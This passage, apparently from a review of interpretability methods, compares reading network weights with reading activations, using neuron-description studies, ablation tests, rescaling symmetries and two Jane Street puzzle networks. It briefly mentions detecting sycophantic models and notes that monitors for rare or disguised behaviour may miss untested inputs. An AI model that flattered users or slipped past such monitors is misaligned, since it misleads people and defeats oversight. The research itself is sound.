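2. It adjusts h by gradient descent to minimise the loss −λ · log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards scores that single out a few tokens, and the rest penalises directions far from w. The constant λ sets the balance.
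3. It keeps v as one "vocabulary channel" of the neuron.
4. It finds the tokens with the most extreme scores in this channel and masks them, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
5. It starts again with a new random h, for 50 rounds in total.

Without the masking, almost every round finds the same direction. Over 20 rounds, the channels together accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length with masking and 19% without. Avrahamy and colleagues also masked "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in training, and their unusually long or short vectors would otherwise pull the search toward them. Processing one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 6.7 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so all 32 layers take about 214 hours.

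Four runs from different random starts found largely the same channels, with an average overlap of 0.8 between the sets of top tokens (1 would mean identical sets). This is reassuring because a search this flexible, in a space of thousands of dimensions, might find directions with high kurtosis near almost any vector. The channels also add to what the ordinary projection shows. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 in the projection of w itself.

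The channels of one Llama neuron are fairly easy to interpret together. Its gate weights have a channel for *instruction* and *directions*, its w_in has channels for *instructions*, *loyalty* and *control*, and its output weights have channels for *follow*, *orders* and *obedience*. A Gemma neuron has two different functions, depending on the sign of its activation. On code with comparison and minus signs, its activation is positive and it promotes words such as *negative* and *positive*. On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53 and it promotes *wasn't*, *until* and *wait*.

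ROTATE finds these directions from the weights alone, but the descriptions and tests use data. Avrahamy and colleagues collected activations on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then gave a language model each channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that activated the channel most, and asked it to describe the channel. They ran two tests on 100 random neurons in each of four layers.

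The faithfulness test used 80 examples written by a language model, 40 that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the matching examples activated its neuron significantly more on average. The completeness test used texts that strongly activated a neuron. For each text, a language model had to pick the description of the channel that lined up best with it from five options, so guessing would score 0.20. The comparison method used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. The SAE features closest to a neuron's weights served as its channels and were described in two ways. The table gives the better SAE result in each case.

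| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs throughout, but the comparison somewhat favours ROTATE because these SAEs were trained to describe the residual stream, not individual neurons' weights. More than half of the Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. In Llama, the results were weaker in earlier layers, as one would expect if those layers don't share the output vocabulary's directions. At layer 8, faithfulness was about 0.49 and completeness was 0.36.

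They also removed single channels from the weights. Removing a channel from the gate weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. The way they assigned texts partly explains this result, because each text went to the channel it lined up with most. The test on output weights avoids this problem. They inserted the weight vector into the model in place of a token and had the model generate text from it. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens in the text by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%.

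The ROTATE paper combined its channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with other researchers' descriptions, which were based on strongly activating texts. A language model judged which description better explained a given activation. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose ROTATE's description in 63% to 69% of cases. On the top 100 texts, ROTATE had hardly any advantage over a method that combined activating texts with ordinary vocabulary projection. This suggests that the weights are most useful for describing behaviour that doesn't appear in the most strongly activating texts. Some neurons adjust the model's confidence or track position, for instance, by working in directions unrelated to any token, and ROTATE can't describe these.

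### Estimating what a network does on average

Researchers can also estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, instead start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how the activations in each layer are distributed.

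A small network shows both the idea and its main difficulty. Draw two inputs independently from the standard bell curve and let

h₁ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

A weighted sum of variables that follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve. Both pre-activations in the first layer have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and applying ReLU to such a variable gives an average of 0.40. We can therefore calculate the averages of h₁ and h₂ from the weights without sampling any inputs.

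The next layer's average activation is harder to estimate because its pre-activation, h₁ − h₂, doesn't follow a bell curve. For instance, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons are off. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. A bell curve with the same mean and variance would give h₃ an average of 0.33, which is 17% higher than the true average of 0.28.

To correct such errors, Wu and colleagues track cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Wu and colleagues choose a highest order K and carry the cumulants up to that order through the network. At a matrix multiplication, they combine the cumulants using the weights. At an activation function,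 they approximate the function with a polynomial and compute the new cumulants from the old. The first-order cumulants at the output are the estimated averages.

Wider layers help because each pre-activation sums more activations, which usually brings its distribution closer to a bell curve. For random networks of fixed depth and width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that if the network is wide enough and the required accuracy high enough, the best version of their method needs about n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU and gave similar results with GELU and tanh.

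In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which currently goes into minor steps that the programmers haven't optimised.

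The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 for inputs below it, so the average output is a probability. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will usually not appear in 5,695 samples. Using about the same number of operations as sampling, the method estimated such probabilities with a relative error below 30%. The researchers, who work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hope to use this to train networks to avoid dangerous failures that are too rare to appear in a sample.

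Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether their method can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate has to be very accurate. Their guarantees don't cover trained weights, which are far from random. They expect that handling trained networks will require information about how training produced the weights. In one experiment, they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suspect this was because the weights became less random during training.

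The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. In the exclusive-or network from earlier, the same weights give an average output of 1/2 if all four pairs of inputs are equally likely, but 0 if the two inputs always agree. For a language model, nobody has a formula for the texts people will write, so an average over real use has to rely on examples.

### Can language models read weights?

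Some researchers now give a network's weights to a large language model and ask it what the weights do. Takehi and colleagues at MIT called this "weight-space programming" in a blog post of 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, and write and edit weights directly. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that the model interpreted small networks from their raw weights alone, but used code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models.

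Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, could read a network's weights. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, each with three convolutional layers followed by a hidden dense layer and an output layer. He then pasted all of a network's weights into a prompt as text and asked Claude what the network had learned to recognise. Claude had no calculator and could not run the network.

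Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence, and the weights supported its answer. It noticed that many hidden neurons' output weights had one sign for classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the opposite sign for the other six. In CIFAR-10's usual label order, those four classes are vehicles and the rest are animals.

Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without training a new network, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split in its new place but still named the classes in the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, for example taking the automobile and truck for a deer and a horse. When he shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed the network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%.

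Claude made similar mistakes on less familiar datasets. In a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it correctly found that a feature related to the colour green favoured output 4, which stood for trees. But it concluded that the network recognised animals and that output 4 was a frog.

These results suggest that Claude can calculate accurately with weights near the input and output, and then fills in their meaning from datasets it knows. Ahmed ran most tests only once, with one model. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be too hard for any reader, so a model with a calculator might do better. Takehi and colleagues explained in their prompt what each input to the game-playing network stood for, which made the meaning of the first layer's weights obvious. Rumelhart and colleagues had the same advantage with their family trees.

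Practice and help with the arithmetic seem to matter a great deal in predicting a network's outputs from its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model of 3 billion weights that learned to do this for tiny transformers with one layer, a stream of 8 numbers and 16 hidden neurons. The language model succeeded only when the researchers broke the calculation into explicit steps. The paper concludes that the obstacle is combining the steps, not access to the weights.

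*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives language models 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks and write working control programs as weights without running them. They couldn't yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. On the 38 tasks that it and a newer OpenAI model both attempted, Claude scored 0.546 and the OpenAI model scored 0.568.

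Takehi and colleagues also tested whether their model could identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. According to Ahmed, it couldn't do so from the weights alone, but it could with access to the attention patterns the two models produced on actual text.

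## What can the activations show without the weights?

Recording a network's activations shows which inputs each neuron responds to in practice. The weights alone can mislead about this, as they did for the depletion neuron in OLMo-7B. Researchers can record activations without reading the weights, because the network applies the weights when it runs.

The usual procedure is to run the network on a large set of texts or images and record one neuron's activation on each. The inputs with the highest activations are the neuron's top-activating examples. A person or a language model looks for what these examples have in common and writes a description, such as "days of the week". The next step is to test whether the description predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs.

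### Automatic descriptions

Describing neurons by hand is slow. One expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron for Llama 3.1 8B, so all 458,752 would take roughly 27,500 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4. They described all 307,200 hidden neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

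1. It collects text excerpts in which the neuron is most active.
2. GPT-4 receives these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 then acts as a "simulator". It receives only the description and ten further excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, and predicts the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
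4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, although the simulator missed the activation on the last token. A high score therefore depends mostly on predicting the largest activations well.

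Most descriptions scored badly. The average was about 0.15, and only around 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, reached 0.8. In OpenAI's summary of the same title, the researchers call most of these well-explained neurons "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in *Automated Interpretability* that scores fell in later layers and dropped sharply when the method described larger models. A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the simulator may have applied it badly, or the neuron may do something that no short description can capture.

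*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) improved the method and applied it to every hidden neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The texts came from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages. Because gated neurons can have large negative activations, each neuron's most positive and most negative examples were described separately. One neuron's activations were high on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

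For each set of examples, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Scores can differ widely between candidates. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, one about the capital letters A and B scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The researchers trained a small language model as the simulator to make so many scores affordable. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

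They compared the results with a human expert's descriptions of 100 neurons. The table gives average scores from their trained simulator and from a larger Llama model without special training.

| Descriptions | Trained simulator | Untrained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The automatic method's advantage is modest and comes partly from having more attempts, since the expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron. The scores also depend heavily on the simulator. The trained simulator learned from machine-written descriptions, and Choi and colleagues warn that it may have picked up patterns that mean nothing to a human reader. The increase from the earlier score of 0.15 to 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that descriptions became four times better, especially as the two projects also used different models and texts.

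*NeuronScope* (2026) drops the assumption that each neuron has one meaning. It splits candidate descriptions into simple parts, groups these into separate meanings, and revises each one using the neuron's activations. Avrahamy and colleagues found with ROTATE that weights can help too.

### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the GPT-2 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They put phrases that fitted each description into new sentences and measured whether the neuron activated. They also collected phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the description.

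On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003. Among these neurons, descriptions with higher scores were no more accurate.

The original scoring method can easily miss such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron all contain "2000", so they fit the description. If one excerpt in a hundred contains "2001", there is a 95% chance that none of the five random excerpts does. The wrong description can then get a perfect score.

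Some of the mismatch comes from the ambiguity of natural language. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing explanations, though most people would find it harder to read.

Another remedy is to design inputs instead of waiting for informative ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model investigates neurons in image networks. It can generate or edit a picture, measure how the activation changes and plan its next experiment. For instance, removing the snow from a picture of a skier would show whether the neuron responds to the snow or the skier.

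### How many neurons are active at once?

According to Atkinson and Feucht, neurons tend to activate rarely, which is one reason random texts are a poor test of a neuron's description. But the number of active neurons for a typical token depends on the activation function and on what counts as active.

With ReLU, the natural rule is to count a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. By this rule, half the neurons in the random ReLU networks described earlier are active. Training can lower this share by making most pre-activations negative. If the pre-activations in a layer follow a bell curve with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, 2.3% of the neurons are active.

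With GELU and the same pre-activations, almost every neuron has a nonzero activation, though most are small negative numbers. About 75% of the activations exceed 0.01 in absolute value, and 28% exceed 0.1. A gated SwiGLU neuron outputs exactly zero only if one of its two pre-activations is exactly zero, so practically every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on every token if any nonzero output counts as active.

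In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted a neuron in a speech model as active if its activation was among the largest 1% in its layer, ignoring the sign. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, about 31 are therefore active at any moment, whatever the sound. The rule is useful for finding out which neurons respond to a particular sound, but it can't measure how many neurons are active, because it sets that number in advance.

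### The rest of a neuron's range

Top-activating examples show only how a neuron behaves when its activation is highest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

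| Images, from highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 0.2% of images matter more than average, accounting for 1.5% of the effect, but a description based only on them leaves out nearly everything else the neuron does. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top examples alone would not have shown its response to the animals.

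Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. In one test, they replaced the neuron's real activations with predictions from its description, and their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

These numbers come from an image model, and the shares may differ in language models. But Choi and colleagues also found cases in Llama where the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the top range. Some newer tests therefore sample from a wider range of activations. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lists one by the research group EleutherAI that draws examples from different levels of activation. A language model then judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description.

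### Another dataset, another meaning

The choice of texts can completely change a neuron's apparent meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT. They took the vector its last layer computes to represent a whole sentence and treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron. These entries belong to the residual stream, so they are not hidden neurons of an MLP block.

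The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 had its highest values on questions about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking out or handling objects. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern, but their conclusion about the neuron would have depended on which dataset they used.

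To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Two annotators examined each group. Both found a pattern in 80% of groups from a neuron's top examples, compared with 14% of random groups. But they also found one in 82% of groups from randomly chosen directions in the 768-dimensional space. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

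Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by where sentences lie in that space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region, so that topic differs from one dataset to another. The annotators' tendency to see patterns probably added to the effect.

Some meanings did carry over between datasets. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs of a common word and a neuron showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

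The illusion may be less severe for hidden neurons, whose axes are special because of the activation function. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token should behave more consistently. Its experiments used the Pile, a mixed collection, and each set of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's parts. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations were all in one kind of text.

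Pooling datasets doesn't fully solve the problem either. In BERT, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped for only 38% of dataset pairs. For the other pairs, the dataset with higher activations would fill the top of a combined list and hide the other's pattern. Looking at each dataset separately, and at more than the highest activations, avoids this.

### Ablation and steering

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept without affecting the network's output. Its output weights may be tiny, for example, or a later neuron may cancel its contribution. This can't be seen in recorded activations, so researchers change an activation during a run, let the rest of the network continue, and compare the output with the original.

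Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Suppose the activation ranges from 4 to 6, averages 5, and is 6 on a particular text. Zero ablation lowers it by 6, to a value the rest of the network has never received from this neuron. Arora and colleagues warn about such unfamiliar values and mostly use averages. Replacing the activation with its average lowers it by only 1, which tests whether the variation matters but keeps the neuron's constant contribution. The two methods can therefore give different estimates of a neuron's importance.

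Lin and colleagues used zero ablation on a speech model that identifies speakers. They found neurons that were active mainly for male or mainly for female voices, then set those neurons' output weights to zero, which has the same effect on the output as setting their activations to zero. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the model's error rate.

| Neurons removed | Male speakers | Female speakers |
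|---|---|---|
| "Male" neurons | +22.4 | +2.2 |
| "Female" neurons | +4.1 | +18.6 |

This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to recognise the corresponding speakers, since removing them harmed recognition of the other group much less.

Huang and colleagues got a less encouraging result for the GPT-2 descriptions. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from another prompt. If neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers tried this with numbers, verbs, times and places.

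On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because they had activated on the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the problem seems to have been the written descriptions, not the activations. The effects also required large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept produced 80% of the effect, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

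Steering sets activations to chosen values, usually to produce a particular change in the output. For example, Arora and colleagues steered small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to change its answers about state capitals. A specific, predicted change is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because it is harder to produce by accident, whereas damage to almost any part of a network can lower its accuracy.

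Both methods measure a neuron's total effect, which may travel through many connections. A neuron may therefore be connected to the output even if ablating it has no effect, as in the rewired exclusive-or network. A large effect doesn't show which later neurons were involved.

Experimenters can isolate a single route by holding all the other activations at their original values. But each test covers only one of the billions of routes in a large model, and only for the inputs tested.

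### When activations are enough

Many practical tasks don't require knowing how the weights produce the activations. For example, someone who wants to detect when a model is processing medical text can train a linear probe, a small classifier that reads activations in the same way as the linear heads described earlier. The probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, and training it doesn't require understanding the network's weights. If the probe makes few enough errors on new examples, tracing the network's weights would add little. Similarly, a developer who finds that steering reliably changes an unwanted answer can test the benefits and side effects directly.

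There is some evidence that simple methods like these work well. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels. Choi and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions helped people find previously unknown false associations behind errors in Llama, even though the descriptions don't explain how the model reaches its answers.

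Activations were also a better guide than weights to which neurons to keep in one direct comparison. Lin and colleagues removed about 80% of a speech model's hidden neurons and then trained the rest further. The model performed better when they protected neurons that had responded to speech sounds, gender or pitch than when they kept the neurons with the largest weights. Weight size is a crude measure, however, and a more careful analysis of the weights might have done better.

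A probe can work well using neurons that have no special connection to the concept it detects. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recognise the concepts in the GPT-2 descriptions and measured their accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect probe. The average was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions matched the concept and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor basis for deciding which neurons to edit.

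The main practical risk is that a probe, description or steering method may fail on inputs unlike those used to test it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk for its neuron descriptions, which capture a correlation without explaining its cause. Regular testing may be enough to catch such failures in a classifier that sorts ordinary customer messages. Testing is much less reassuring for a monitor meant to catch rare or disguised behaviour, because the test data may lack the inputs that matter most.

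## Why do weights and activations have to be read together?

Each activation is multiplied by a weight on its way to a neuron in the next layer, so it has no effect on that neuron if either value is zero. A large activation or a large weight alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron has much influence. In a ReLU network, you can even multiply a neuron's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes.

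### The same function with different numbers

The exclusive-or network from earlier computes y = h₁ − 2h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). We can make a second version by multiplying the input weights and bias of h₂ by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10. The table compares the two versions at the input (1, 1).

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights of h₂ | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Bias of h₂ | −1 | −10 |
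| Activation of h₂ | 1 | 10 |
| Output weight of h₂ | −2 | −0.2 |
| Contribution to y | −2 | −2 |

The other hidden neuron, h₁, has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 1 in both versions. The two networks give the same output for every input, and the contributions of h₁ and h₂ are 2 and −2 in both. Comparing only the activations would make h₁ look more important than h₂ in the original network and less important in the rescaled one. Comparing only the sizes of the output weights would reverse the ranking in each network.

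This works for any positive factor c because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) worked out which changes of this kind each activation function allows. ReLU allows reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), leaky ReLU allows the same changes as ReLU, tanh allows only a change of sign, and GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid allow no rescaling. If h₂ used GELU, for example, the rescaling would change its contribution at (1, 1) from −1.68 to −2.00.

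Gated neurons allow rescaling even though SiLU doesn't. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is proportional to w_in · x, so multiplying w_in by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution to the layer's output unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way. Because w_in can be, the size of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU, is partly arbitrary. This is not true of GPT-2, which has ordinary GELU neurons, but even there an activation's influence depends on the neuron's output weights.

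Some of what activations or weights show separately is unaffected by rescaling. Rescaling by a positive factor multiplies a neuron's activation by the same amount on every input, so its top-activating examples stay the same. The cosines between its weight vectors don't change either. But rescaling makes comparisons between neurons unreliable, such as rankings by average activation or weight size.

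Engineers use such rankings to decide which parts of a model to remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested rankings based on the size of the weights' gradients. Kim rescaled attention heads, which compute their attention weights from the product of two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Multiplying one set by c and dividing the other by c leaves the product unchanged. In the most extreme of 14 comparisons, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After the removal, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is about chance for two classes.

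Trained models are usually less lopsided than this. Kim examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the two sets of weights. But some compression methods deliberately rescale neighbouring layers, and anyone who ranks components afterwards will be ranking the rescaled numbers. Multiplying each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it avoids the problem. In the exclusive-or network, the product is −2 both before the change (1 × −2) and after it (10 × −0.2).

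### Why a contribution is not an effect

An activation's effect is how much the output would change if the activation changed. This can differ from the activation's contribution to a later neuron because neurons have thresholds.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and receives contributions of 4 and −10. Its pre-activation is −6, so it outputs 0. Without the 4, its pre-activation would be −10 and it would still output 0, so the 4 has no effect on the output. If the second contribution were −3 instead, removing the 4 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

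Two neurons can also back each other up. Let

n = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

y = 1 − n

and suppose that h₁ and h₂ are both 1. Then n is 0 and y is 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves y at 1, because the other is enough to keep n off. Setting both to zero lowers y to 0. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Contributions can also cancel further along, as they did in the rewired exclusive-or network.

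The effect of replacing an activation also depends on the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions changed practically nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a usual size of about 2.5. The neurons' contribution was large, but it acted much like a bias and carried no information about the particular city. Ten further questions gave the same result.

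### A puzzle network built by hand

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. Solvers had all the weights and one example, in which the text "vegetable dog" gave an output of 0. The network outputs 0 for almost every text. A blog post by the company follows one solver, a student called Alex.

All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could see that someone had designed the network by hand. It had about 2,500 linear layers with ReLUs between them. He started at the end, where the second-to-last layer had 48 neurons in three groups of 16. The groups had the same weights, and their biases differed only by 1 from one group to the next. The last layer multiplied the three groups by 1, −2 and 1. For each of 16 numbers v, the network therefore computed

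ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a constant stored in the biases. The table works this out for x = 100.

| v | ReLU(v − x − 1) | ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 103 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 − 6 + 4 = 0 |

If v is a whole number below x, none of the three pre-activations is positive and the result is 0. If v equals x, only the third neuron is on and the result is 1. If v is above x by a whole number d, the result is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1), which is 0. So the formula tests whether v equals x. It works only for whole numbers, since v = 100.5 would give 0.5, but every number in this network is whole.

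The last layer adds the 16 results and a bias of −15, so 16 matches give an output of 1 and a single mismatch lowers it to 0.

The biases therefore revealed the 16 target numbers. Looking for the inputs that activate these neurons most would have led away from the answer, because the activations grow without limit as v moves further above the target. When v is 103, the three neurons for v have activations of 2, 3 and 4, but on an exact match only one of them is active, with an activation of 1.

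Alex still had to find a text that produced the 16 target numbers, and he made little progress using the weights alone. He turned the network into a system of equations, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it was on, and ran a program designed to solve such systems, but it didn't finish. He then simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons just copied a value, so he merged them with the neurons they copied. He also merged neurons with identical inputs and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. This reduced about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the program still didn't finish. He then worked out the largest value each neuron could reach, which allowed him to switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. After a day, the solver had cut 200,000 variables to 20,000,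 but it got no further.

Alex then asked what function someone would choose for a puzzle that no search could solve. An obvious candidate was a hash function, which turns a text into a fixed-length string of numbers and is designed to be very hard to reverse. The layer widths also supported this, because they repeated the same pattern 32 times, like the repeated rounds of a hash function. To identify the function, Alex ran texts through the network and compared the activations near the end with the outputs of several common hash functions. Only MD5 matched. MD5 produces 16 numbers between 0 and 255, so the chance of an accidental match on even one text is about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

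The network computed a text's MD5 hash and checked it against the hash stored in the biases. Hints in the puzzle suggested that the answer was two English words in lower case. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

The matching activations didn't prove that the network computed MD5 for every text, and its output was wrong for texts of more than 32 characters. To find out why, Alex searched the activations for the intermediate values of the MD5 calculation, which showed him which neurons held them. He then followed the calculation through the layers and found that the first seven stored the text's length incorrectly. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which MD5 records as 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 plus 1 × 256), but the network recorded 384, 0, 0, 0. The puzzle's designers hadn't known about this mistake.

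Alex's search shows how the kinds of evidence can fit together. The structure of the layers suggested a hash function, the activations identified which one, and the biases held the target. The length of the search doesn't show that weights are unreadable, because he had already read the last two layers correctly and was trying to reverse a function designed to be irreversible. A trained network would be harder to read in most respects, because its weights are not whole numbers and nobody has written down the algorithm it uses.

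### A trained network in pieces

Jane Street's second puzzle gave solvers a neural network split into 97 unlabelled pieces. The network had 48 residual blocks, each with an input matrix and an output matrix, and a final linear layer. Solvers also had 10,000 examples of inputs and predictions. They had to match each input matrix with its output matrix and then put the blocks in order. There are about 10¹²² possible combinations of pairings and orderings.

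The blog post *I Dropped a Neural Net* describes the first solution. Its matching step used only the weights. For each possible pair, the solver multiplied the two matrices and added up the diagonal entries of the product, which equals the sum of the dot products between each hidden neuron's input and output weights. This sum was clearly negative in all 48 true pairs, so the neurons tended to subtract from what they read, which helps to stop the residual stream from growing. The sum's absolute value, divided by the size of the whole product, was at least 1.76 for true pairs and at most 0.58 for false ones. The data still helped, because the solver had first noticed the pattern by training a similar network on the examples.

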